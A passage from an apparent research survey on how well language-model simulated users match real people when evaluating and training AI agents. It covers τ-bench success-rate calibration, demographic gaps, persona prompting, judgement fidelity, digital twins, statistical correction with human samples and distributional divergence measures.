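The success-rate score in the index adapts a method from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). They first tested how much the choice of simulated user matters, keeping the agent, tasks and scoring the same. With GPT-4o as the agent on all of τ-bench's shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake the new customer's cooperation for an improvement in the agent.

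Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people on 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four of the 18 tasks each. Most demographic groups had about 40 participants.

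The calibration error measures how far the agent's success with simulated users is from its success with people, group by group:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the success rate on difficulty group *i*, and wᵢ is that group's share of the tasks people completed. The bars indicate absolute value, so the size of each gap counts but not its direction. In the hardest group, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States, a gap of 30.8 points. In the group with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21 points in the other direction. The error averaged 15.1 points over all six groups. This is much larger than the 4.8-point difference in overall success (50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with people), because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in the error.

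According to the paper, simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. A task on which the agent succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 24% chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% group by bad luck. When a person or the same simulator tries that task again, the agent will on average do better than 0%. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

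Regression to the mean could have a large effect. If the true success rates of τ-bench's tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time in later runs, and tasks with three successes about 57%. A simulator that matched people exactly would still have a calibration error of about 8.6 points. This is only an illustration, since the real spread is unknown. On these assumptions, regression to the mean would explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but only about 3 of the 21 points in the 60% group. Chance may account for some of the rest, since each group contained just three tasks. Rerunning the simulated users after sorting the tasks, and comparing people with the new results, would have avoided the problem.

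It doesn't affect comparisons between groups of people, because the simulated figures are the same for all of them. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited by race and dialect together, so the results can't separate their effects.

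The gap widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the first group and 33.4% with the second, although the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The agent's success rate with simulated users was about the same as with White speakers of Standard American English, so it overstated how well the agent served the others.

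In both this study and the Sim2Real one, the agent did better overall with simulated users, by about 5 points here and by up to 14 in Sim2Real. Simulated users mostly made the agent's job easier in Sim2Real. This study seems to conflict with that, largely because of the hardest tasks, where regression to the mean is strongest. The 5-point gap is between success rates of 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with people on the same selection of tasks. The 50.0% follows automatically from taking equal numbers of tasks from groups with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The 67–76% success rates with simulated users come from a different selection of tasks, so they shouldn't be compared with the 45.2%. The two studies also used different agents and simulators, so there is no reason to expect the same gap.

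Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the sorting problem by defining a task's difficulty as the average success rate across all 31 simulators, so chance results from any one model have little effect. A simulator can evidently reproduce people's success rates without behaving as they do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error by their measure was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but its overall index was only 60.3 because its style and reactions were so unlike people's.

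Conversations with simulated users can also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was at fault. With people, the user was at fault in 62.2% of cases and the agent in 24.5%. With simulated users, the user was at fault in 40.0% and the agent in 48.9%. An agent trained on the simulated conversations would get plenty of practice at correcting its own mistakes, but less at noticing that the user has misunderstood something.

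### Telling the simulator to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less easy to serve by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the request for frustration. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

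Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words sparingly. The calibration error fell for the groups that simulated users had represented worst, including speakers of African American Vernacular English and participants in India, but it rose for speakers of Standard American English. The new prompt also moved 11 of the 18 tasks into a different difficulty group, which they take as evidence that prompts strongly affect difficulty. But repeating the five runs with the old prompt would also move a task with a true success rate of 50% into a different group about three times in four.

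Simulators can also overdo what the prompt asks for. Many of τ-bench's original instructions describe the customer's mood as well as the task. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models turned these descriptions into melodrama. Told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. With the mood instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters and its rate of frustration words was 16.7%, compared with 514 characters and 2.1% without them.

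Zhu and colleagues call this "directive amplification". An instruction such as "be angry" doesn't specify how angry a real customer would be, so the intensity depends on which model plays the customer. This can make the same benchmark harder or easier. When the researchers removed the mood instructions, the agent's average success on shop tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains for all six simulators. On airline tasks it hardly changed.

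Exaggerated emotion can't be the whole reason for the gain. GPT-4o's tone was nearly the same with and without the instructions, yet its success rate rose the most, from 60.5% to 77.2%. Some of the instructions told customers to insist on something, and removing those may have made the task easier. Results from single runs are also noisy. In one condition, GPT-4o's airline score was 42% in one run and 50% in another.

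Their alternative is to show the simulator how a particular person writes. They had GPT-4o read the past chatbot conversations of 7,275 WildChat users and write a profile of each. A profile contains up to 15 commands, such as leaving out the full stop in short replies, with examples from the user's messages to show how strong each habit should be. Before testing, the researchers removed any examples that came from the test conversation.

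GPT-4o then judged whether simulated and real conversations matched on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Both averages include technical knowledge, which matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects (manner, style, information sharing and pacing), the average rose from about 7% to 33%. That is a big improvement, but two-thirds of those comparisons still failed, and no people checked GPT-4o's judgements.

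When these profiles played τ-bench customers, the agent's success fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a realistic stress test, and some of the failures seem to fit that description. In one, a terse customer asked to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. But in another, the script required the customer to keep demanding a refund without ever agreeing to cancel, and a hesitant persona said yes at the first offer. That failure is weak evidence of how the agent would do with people, because the simulator had dropped the task to keep up the style.

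### Paid participants are not customers either

The people in these customer-service experiments were also playing roles. A participant told to return an air purifier doesn't own it and loses nothing if the return fails. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), Chen argues that because participants are assigned their goals, researchers can't use their conversations to test whether a simulator gives up, stalls or loses interest when a real customer would.

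The objection is sound, but real customers could give an agent a success rate either above or below the 63.6% and 45.2% in the two studies. Paid participants may be more persistent than customers, who can simply leave. But customers know what they ordered and have their own money at stake, so they may make fewer of the mistakes that spoiled the participants' conversations.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how real and simulated users react when a chatbot challenges or endorses something the user has said. Simulators wrote the user's next message in about 1,800 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Of the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

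Whether the chatbot was right affected this simulator's pushback more than real users'. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 21.1% of the time when a judge model considered the chatbot's position correct and 48.8% when it did not. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time, respectively. The simulator often disputed the view it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

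Part of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, about a fifth of the simulator's replies claimed that the chatbot had misunderstood, and in a sample of these, roughly half were really insistence. Counting half of all such replies as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 points to about 5. Language models did all the labelling. The challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

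Even so, Huang's test separates how often a simulator does something from what prompts it, which totals like those in the User-Sim Index can't do. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, responded to disagreement much as people did but pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, about twice as often as people. Showing GPT-6 Luna real replies from similar situations brought its overall pushback rate closer to people's, but it still didn't push back more when challenged. Such examples may teach a simulator how users write but not when they object.

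Chen's own data come from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talks to parents looking for a partner for their child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the parent's next message based on the conversation so far. A judge model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

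The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "busy", the simulator asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient made non-buyers only 0.10 points too keen, but it also made buyers 0.19 points too reluctant. The difference between the two groups' errors barely changed, and Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which parents should be.

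The persistent difference between buyers and non-buyers is weak evidence of a fault in the simulator. The parents knew things about their own intentions that they hadn't yet typed and might reveal in their next message. A simulator that had only the conversation so far could predict perfectly on average and would still make eventual non-buyers look too keen and eventual buyers too reluctant. This pattern appeared after the prompt change, when the average error across both groups was close to zero.

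The results with the ordinary prompt are harder to dismiss, because the simulated parents were too keen overall. The error was greatest just after the agent made a sales pitch, when real parents appeared to be considering the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated parents 75.2%. An agent trained with these simulated parents would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

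## Do simulated judgements match human judgements?

When a simulated user's ratings or choices are used as the reward, they need to match people's. A simulator can have this judgement fidelity in one sense but not another. It may give the verdict that most people would give on an item, such as a conversation with an airline's agent. It may predict a particular person's verdict. Or, when it plays many different users, it may produce the same spread of verdicts as a crowd of people, including the same share of dissatisfied users.

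### Why agreement rates can mislead

Suppose the airline's agent offers to cancel a ticket and book a new one, and 70 of every 100 customers would be satisfied with that. A simulator that is always satisfied agrees with a randomly chosen customer 70% of the time. Another simulator is satisfied at random in 70% of runs, so it has the right spread. It agrees with a random customer only when both are satisfied or both are dissatisfied:

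0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A developer who picked the simulator with the higher agreement rate would therefore pick the one that never represents the dissatisfied 30%. For any uneven split in which a share *p* of people hold the majority view, a simulator that always gives that view has a higher agreement rate than one that reproduces the split. The difference is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is 12 percentage points here.

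Two random customers agree with each other only 58% of the time, so a simulator that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. One of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with the human majority slightly more often than an individual person did, but that alone doesn't make it a better stand-in for people.

Suppose a simulator marks 30% of customers as dissatisfied, matching the real share, and correctly identifies a share *q* of those who really are. For each dissatisfied customer it misses, it wrongly marks a satisfied one as dissatisfied, so its agreement rate is 0.4 + 0.6*q*. Random guessing gives *q* = 0.3 and the 58% agreement above. To exceed the 70% agreement of the simulator that is always satisfied, it has to identify more than half of the dissatisfied customers.

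### Ratings of customer-service agents

In the τ-bench experiment with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, whether they would use it again, and what overall score they would give it. Language models then answered the same questions about the same conversations.

GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, generally rated the agent much higher than the participants did. Its human-likeness ratings were 1.11 points higher, or about 55% of the scale, on a question with three possible answers ("no", "partially" and "yes"). Its ratings for willingness to reuse the agent were 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion 0.15 points lower than the participants did.

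Some of the gap may come from the difference between reading a conversation and having it. Participants also saw some of the agent's intermediate steps in their chat window, and a few said these made its replies seem verbose.

Generous ratings alone do little harm to training, because GRPO uses only differences from the average. Adding one point to every rating changes nothing unless the ratings hit the top of the scale. It matters more whether the simulator and people would rank the conversations in the same order. Zhou and colleagues report the average size of the rating errors, which doesn't show whether the rankings match.

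A simulator can rate like a person without writing like one. Of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, scoring 78.3 out of 100, but its communication style was the least human, scoring 22.1.

The program that checks the database at the end of each conversation matched the participants' judgements no better. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program gave a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it gave a reward of 1. They were therefore at least as likely to judge the agent successful when the program failed a conversation as when it passed one. Their ratings on the other questions were also nearly the same in both cases.

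This doesn't establish that the program was wrong. Participants couldn't see the database, so someone whose refund went to the wrong card may have left satisfied. However, later audits cited by Zhou and colleagues found faulty answers for some tasks in this version of τ-bench. A participant's "no" also doesn't always mean that the agent did badly. The survey had a separate answer for cases where company policy prevented the agent from completing the request and the agent clearly explained this, and 81% of those conversations received a reward of 1.

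The database check and the customer's rating therefore measure different things, and an agent trained only on the check is not rewarded for being clear or efficient.

### Purchases

Participants lose nothing by giving a generous rating, but the parents in Chen's records from the matchmaking service were deciding whether to spend their own money, which makes those records more informative on this point. The simulated parents showed too much interest in buying. Among parents who never paid, the judge model rated 40.1% of the simulated messages as considering the purchase, compared with 21.9% of the real ones. It rated 4.3% of both as deciding to buy. A reward for signs of interest would therefore be more distorted than a reward for a decision to buy.

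The matching 4.3% doesn't show that the simulator picked the right moments or parents. No simulated parent got as far as paying, because the simulator wrote only one message at a time.

The exaggeration also depended on what the agent had just done. After a neutral question, real parents were considering the purchase in 3.5% of messages and simulated parents in 4.7%, a negligible difference. When the agent pressed them to buy, real parents resisted in 18.9% of messages and simulated parents in 10.7%. This error and the much larger one after a sales pitch are worse for training than general leniency, because comparing rewards with their average removes a bonus that every reply receives but not one that goes mainly to pushy replies.

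Chen got similar results when a DeepSeek model played the parents and, in a separate test, when a DeepSeek model judged the messages. The exaggeration is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, although all the conversations came from one Chinese company.

### Individual choices

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could predict which of two advertising descriptions of a home a particular person would prefer. The model received some of the person's earlier choices, along with their written reasons, and predicted their later choices. It was right 61.6% of the time on average, and did better than chance for 79.2% of people.

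Yang found no clear explanation for 56.1% of the errors. In some of the others, the model favoured the longer description. Some people's choices contradicted the preferences they had stated earlier, and some people wrote that the descriptions made no difference to them but still voted confidently for one. Yang concludes that simulated choices may be useful for preliminary checks but can't replace human choices.

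An accuracy of 61.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two descriptions were often not equally good. Yang rated the systems that wrote them using Elo scores, which convert a difference in rating into a predicted win rate. Descriptions from Yang's full system scored 1318 and estate agents' descriptions scored 947, which implies that people would prefer the system's descriptions about 89% of the time. Plain GPT-4o scored 1052, which implies a 65% win rate against the estate agents. On either pairing, a rule that always picked the higher-rated system would be right more than 61.6% of the time without using any information about the person. This comparison favours the rule, since the ratings come from people's choices in the same experiment and the simulator wasn't told which system had written what. But it shows why a simulator of individuals needs to be compared with the majority's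 choice as well as with a coin toss.

The model was also a small one from 2024. A current model might do much better, though it would still have trouble with preferences that people reveal only when they choose.

### Corrections

Users also judge agents by correcting them, for example by telling a coding agent to delete its temporary files before finishing. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns such corrections into lasting rules. The team, which is not the one that recruited the 451 participants, tested the tool mainly on simulated users. To check the simulator, they took 790 moments from five AI researchers' real interactions with agents. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of these moments but not at the other 433.

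The simulator was good at telling when to object. It made a correction at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had made one, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the first figure with the share of the simulator's corrections that came when the researcher had also made one, was 0.906 out of 1.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the simulator's corrections would be spurious, because real users correct agents much less often than in this sample. Suppose they did so in 14% of turns, about as often as WildChat's users criticised the chatbot. In 1,000 turns, the simulator would catch about 133 of the 140 real corrections and add about 52 where the user had no complaint, so roughly 28% of its corrections would be spurious.

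The simulator was also much worse at identifying what the researcher wanted. When the researcher had made a correction, the simulator's feedback recovered the underlying preference only 66.8% of the time. An agent trained on this feedback would usually receive a complaint at the right moment, but about a third of the time the complaint wouldn't convey the right preference. For instance, the researcher might be annoyed by leftover files while the simulator asks for shorter explanations. A check that recorded only whether the user was satisfied would miss this error.

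### What surveys show about simulated opinions

Survey researchers have tested simulated opinions on far more people and questions. Predicting a survey answer differs from predicting a verdict on an agent, but both require the simulator to work out what someone thinks from limited information about them. Researchers can also ask people the same survey questions again and use their consistency as a benchmark for the simulator.

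In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated the main measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and answers as that person. The researchers removed from this information the questions being predicted and others that overlapped with them.

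The table gives the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The third column divides each accuracy by people's own consistency, as researchers often do. The last column rescales accuracy so that always giving the sample's most common answer scores 0% and matching people's own consistency scores 100%.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative to people's consistency | Progress beyond the commonest answer |
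|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic simulation is barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, so knowing someone's age, race and politics adds almost no accuracy here. Dividing accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers hides this, because even giving everyone the same answer scores 75%. An earlier version of the study became well known for a figure calculated this way. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reported that the simulations replicated people's answers 85% as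 accurately as the people did themselves.

Interviews and surveys do make the simulator more accurate, though. With both, it closes two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, without any training on other participants' answers to the questions. They also roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including answers that vary too little and attitudes that track ideology too closely.

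The interview and surveys didn't help the simulations predict how people played money games, such as one in which a participant decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people played again. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. This matters more than the reassuring survey results if a developer wants to know what users will do, and not just what they say they think.

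### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person built from that person's answers. The best-known public collection, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length, so being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.83. The full twins scored 0.748 on the new outcomes. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734,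 and random answers scored 0.629.

The detailed information was more useful for telling people apart. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins rank the two people correctly.

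When training an agent, ranking replies correctly can matter more than scoring them accurately, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. But the agent usually needs a ranking of two replies to the same person, which this correlation doesn't measure, and 0.20 is also low.

Peng and colleagues' results look much worse than Park and colleagues'. Model quality may be one reason, since the twins mostly ran on GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. A more likely reason is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues' simulator predicted social and political attitudes after reading a long interview on such topics and the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The twins had to predict reactions to new situations. Predicting a user's reaction to something an agent has just said is closer to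 the twins' task.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers were more favourable to hiring algorithms than those of their human counterparts and expressed less concern about online targeting. If the same bias affected judgements of agents, simulated users might approve of automated decisions that real users would object to.

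### Too little variety and too much stereotype

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models also exaggerate the differences between groups. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for one of the models.

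Both problems can arise when a simulator gives every member of a group the group's majority view. Suppose 70% of one group of users and 30% of another, equally large group like an agent's reply. Half of all users like it, and group membership explains 16% of the variation in their verdicts. In the simulation, everyone in the first group likes the reply and no one in the second does, so membership explains all of the variation. Half of the simulated users still like the reply, so a developer who checked only the overall split would not notice the error.

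Pew Research Center, which has tested simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its published polls, reported the same combination in 2026. AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and they represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Simulated answers can also get the relationships between people's characteristics and opinions wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated answers came close to survey averages but reversed some of these relationships.

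A partial remedy may be to ask the model about a group instead of having it play one person at a time. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), earlier work found that language models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate its members. For the airline's offer, a developer could ask what share of customers would be satisfied and use the answer as the reward, which would be 0.7 if the model is accurate. A role-played customer who always gives the majority view would return 1, hiding the 30% who would not be satisfied.

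### Where simulated opinions are useful

Simulated averages can be good enough for some purposes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that language models have predicted the effects in survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. These experiments show different people different versions of a message and measure how much the version changes their answers. A developer choosing between two replies needs a similar prediction, although an average effect is easier to forecast than one user's reaction.

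Simulators also do better on questions that people have already said a lot about. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated polls with real ones. The simulations came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. The comparison comes from Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the result, but the pattern fits the other evidence. A model can learn the answers to often polled questions from its training text, but that text contains no polls about a new agent's replies.

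In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. That is useful when the alternative is to ask nobody. But adding a thousand twins would not improve accuracy the way surveying a thousand people would, because the extra twins would mostly repeat the same error.

### Correcting simulated verdicts with a small human sample

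A developer can have people judge some of the same cases and use their answers to correct that shared error statistically. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this correction with the more common practice of improving the prompt or the model until the simulated answers look human enough. They consider that practice useful for exploration, but it doesn't guarantee how small the remaining error will be. Chen notes their finding that even a model that predicts 90% of responses correctly can bias later estimates by about 30% if its errors are correlated.

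Suppose a simulated user judges 10,000 conversations and is satisfied with 80% of them, a mean of 0.80. The developer also has people's verdicts on 200 of these conversations. On those 200, people's verdicts average 0.62 and the simulator's average 0.78, so the simulator is 0.16 too high. Subtracting this error from the simulated mean gives the corrected estimate:

0.80 − (0.78 − 0.62) = 0.64

The same sum can be written as 0.62 + (0.80 − 0.78). The 0.62 comes from people's verdicts on the 200 conversations. The simulator contributes only the 0.02 adjustment, because it rated those conversations as slightly less satisfying than the full set.

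The correction works only if the 200 paired conversations are representative of the 10,000, for example because they were picked at random. Otherwise the simulator's error on them may differ from its error on the rest. For example, the simulator's scores might be 0.16 too high on short conversations and 0.30 too high on long ones. If half of all conversations were long but people judged only short ones, the developer would still calculate 0.64, but the true figure would be 0.57. A similar bias arises if satisfied customers are more willing to answer a survey.

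Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. If hard tasks make up a larger share of this set than of the full set, the developer has to give them less weight in the correction.

Even with a random sample, the simulator may not add much. With 200 human verdicts alone, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is about 3.4 percentage points. If the simulator and the person disagree on 20% of the paired conversations, the correction reduces this to about 3.0 points, which is what about 265 human verdicts alone would give. If they disagree on 40%, the standard error rises to about 4.3 points. In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator once disagreement exceeds about 26%. To limit the damage from a poor simulator, the developer can multiply the 0.02 adjustment by a weight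 between 0 and 1, using a lower weight when the simulator's verdicts correlate less strongly with people's.

This method corrects the estimate of how satisfied users are on average, but not the reward for any single conversation. Subtracting 0.16 from every simulated verdict would not change GRPO's updates. To improve training, a developer would need many more human verdicts to learn which kinds of conversation the simulator overrates and by how much. They would then have to collect new verdicts as training changes how the agent behaves.

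## Matching a whole population of users, and what tests of realism miss

Suppose an airline's agent refuses to change a ticket. Among real customers, 50% accept the refusal, 30% argue and 20% leave without replying. Among simulated customers, 80% accept, 15% argue and 5% leave. Each simulated conversation could have come from a real customer, so a judge who reads them one at a time would have no reason to reject any. But an agent trained with these simulated customers gets only a quarter as much practice with customers who leave as it would with real ones.

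### Precision, recall and divergence

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can get the proportions wrong. It has low precision if it often does things that real users rarely do, such as promising to recommend the airline to friends. It has low recall if it rarely or never does things that real users do, such as leaving.

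To put numbers on this, let P(c) be the real share of a behaviour *c* and Q(c) the simulated share. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up one term for each behaviour:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]

For the airline's customers, this is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.80) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 ≈ 0.25

The divergence is zero when the shares match exactly, and a high value is a sign of low recall. Leaving is the rarest behaviour but contributes the most here, because the simulator produces it only a quarter as often as people do. If the simulator never produced it, the divergence would be infinite.

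The backward divergence swaps P and Q, and a high value is a sign of low precision:

0.80 ln(0.80/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) = 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.069 ≈ 0.20

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines the two failures. It compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them, M, which is 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125 here:

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) = ½ (0.049 + 0.059) ≈ 0.05

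It is always finite, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

The backward divergence is 0.20 even though real customers do everything this simulator does. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a simulator that does one thing too rarely must do another too often, which raises both divergences. A clear precision failure makes the two divergences more unequal. If 10% of simulated customers promised to recommend the airline, compared with one real customer in a thousand, and the other shares shrank proportionally, the forward divergence would be about 0.10 and the backward one about 0.37.

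### Comparing 24 simulators with real users

The airline example has three behaviours that are easy to count, but open conversations have no such list, so Mehri and colleagues had to derive one. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each one, they gave every simulator a summary of the user's goal and had it hold its own conversation with an assistant. In the prompt, they told the simulator that people make typos, are lazy about typing and reveal information over several messages.

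A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation. The description covered the user's requests, responses to the assistant, background information and style, and labeled what each message did, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. It had to leave out topic words such as "Python", so that people who behaved alike got similar descriptions whatever they were working on. An embedding model turned each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the real and simulated descriptions into 500 groups. P is the share of real conversations in each group, and Q is the share of simulated ones.

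The groups make sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The ranking of the simulators changed little when the researchers used other embedding models, clustering methods and numbers of groups. But the descriptions were essential. When the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, largely because both used the same words about the same subjects.

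The table gives the JS divergence from real users for some of the 24 simulators. For the first row, the researchers matched each conversation with one from a different real user who had a similar goal.

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
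| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

The divergence between the best simulators and real users is about nine times the divergence between two sets of real users on coding, and about twenty times on writing. The divergence between sets of real users is close to the lowest the method could give, because with 5,000 conversations in each set and 500 groups, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.025 between two samples from the same population.

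The KL divergences show a similar gap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, they were 0.260 forward and 0.256 backward, compared with 0.025 in both directions between real users. Mehri and colleagues smoothed the shares before calculating the divergences. Smoothing avoids infinite values when a group contains no simulated users, but it also changes the scale, so the KL figures can be compared with one another but not with the JS figures or the airline example.

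Larger models were not reliably better. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved consistently with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one on both tasks. Ordinary assistant training may be part of the problem. In a small test on writing, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to continue text had a divergence of 0.557, which rose to 0.609 in the assistant built from it.

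Because each group represents a recognisable kind of behaviour, the method also shows where a simulator goes wrong. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposals and pointing out errors. It had low recall for terse, businesslike messages and flat orders, and low precision because it kept adding greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Overall, the simulators matched users' requests and the background they gave more easily than their style.

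### Mixing simulators

One remedy is to let several models play the users. Suppose a second simulated airline customer accepts the refusal 20% of the time, argues 45% of the time and leaves 35% of the time, which is also a poor match for real customers. If the developer picks one of the two simulators at random for each conversation, 50% of simulated customers accept, 30% argue and 20% leave, exactly as real customers do.

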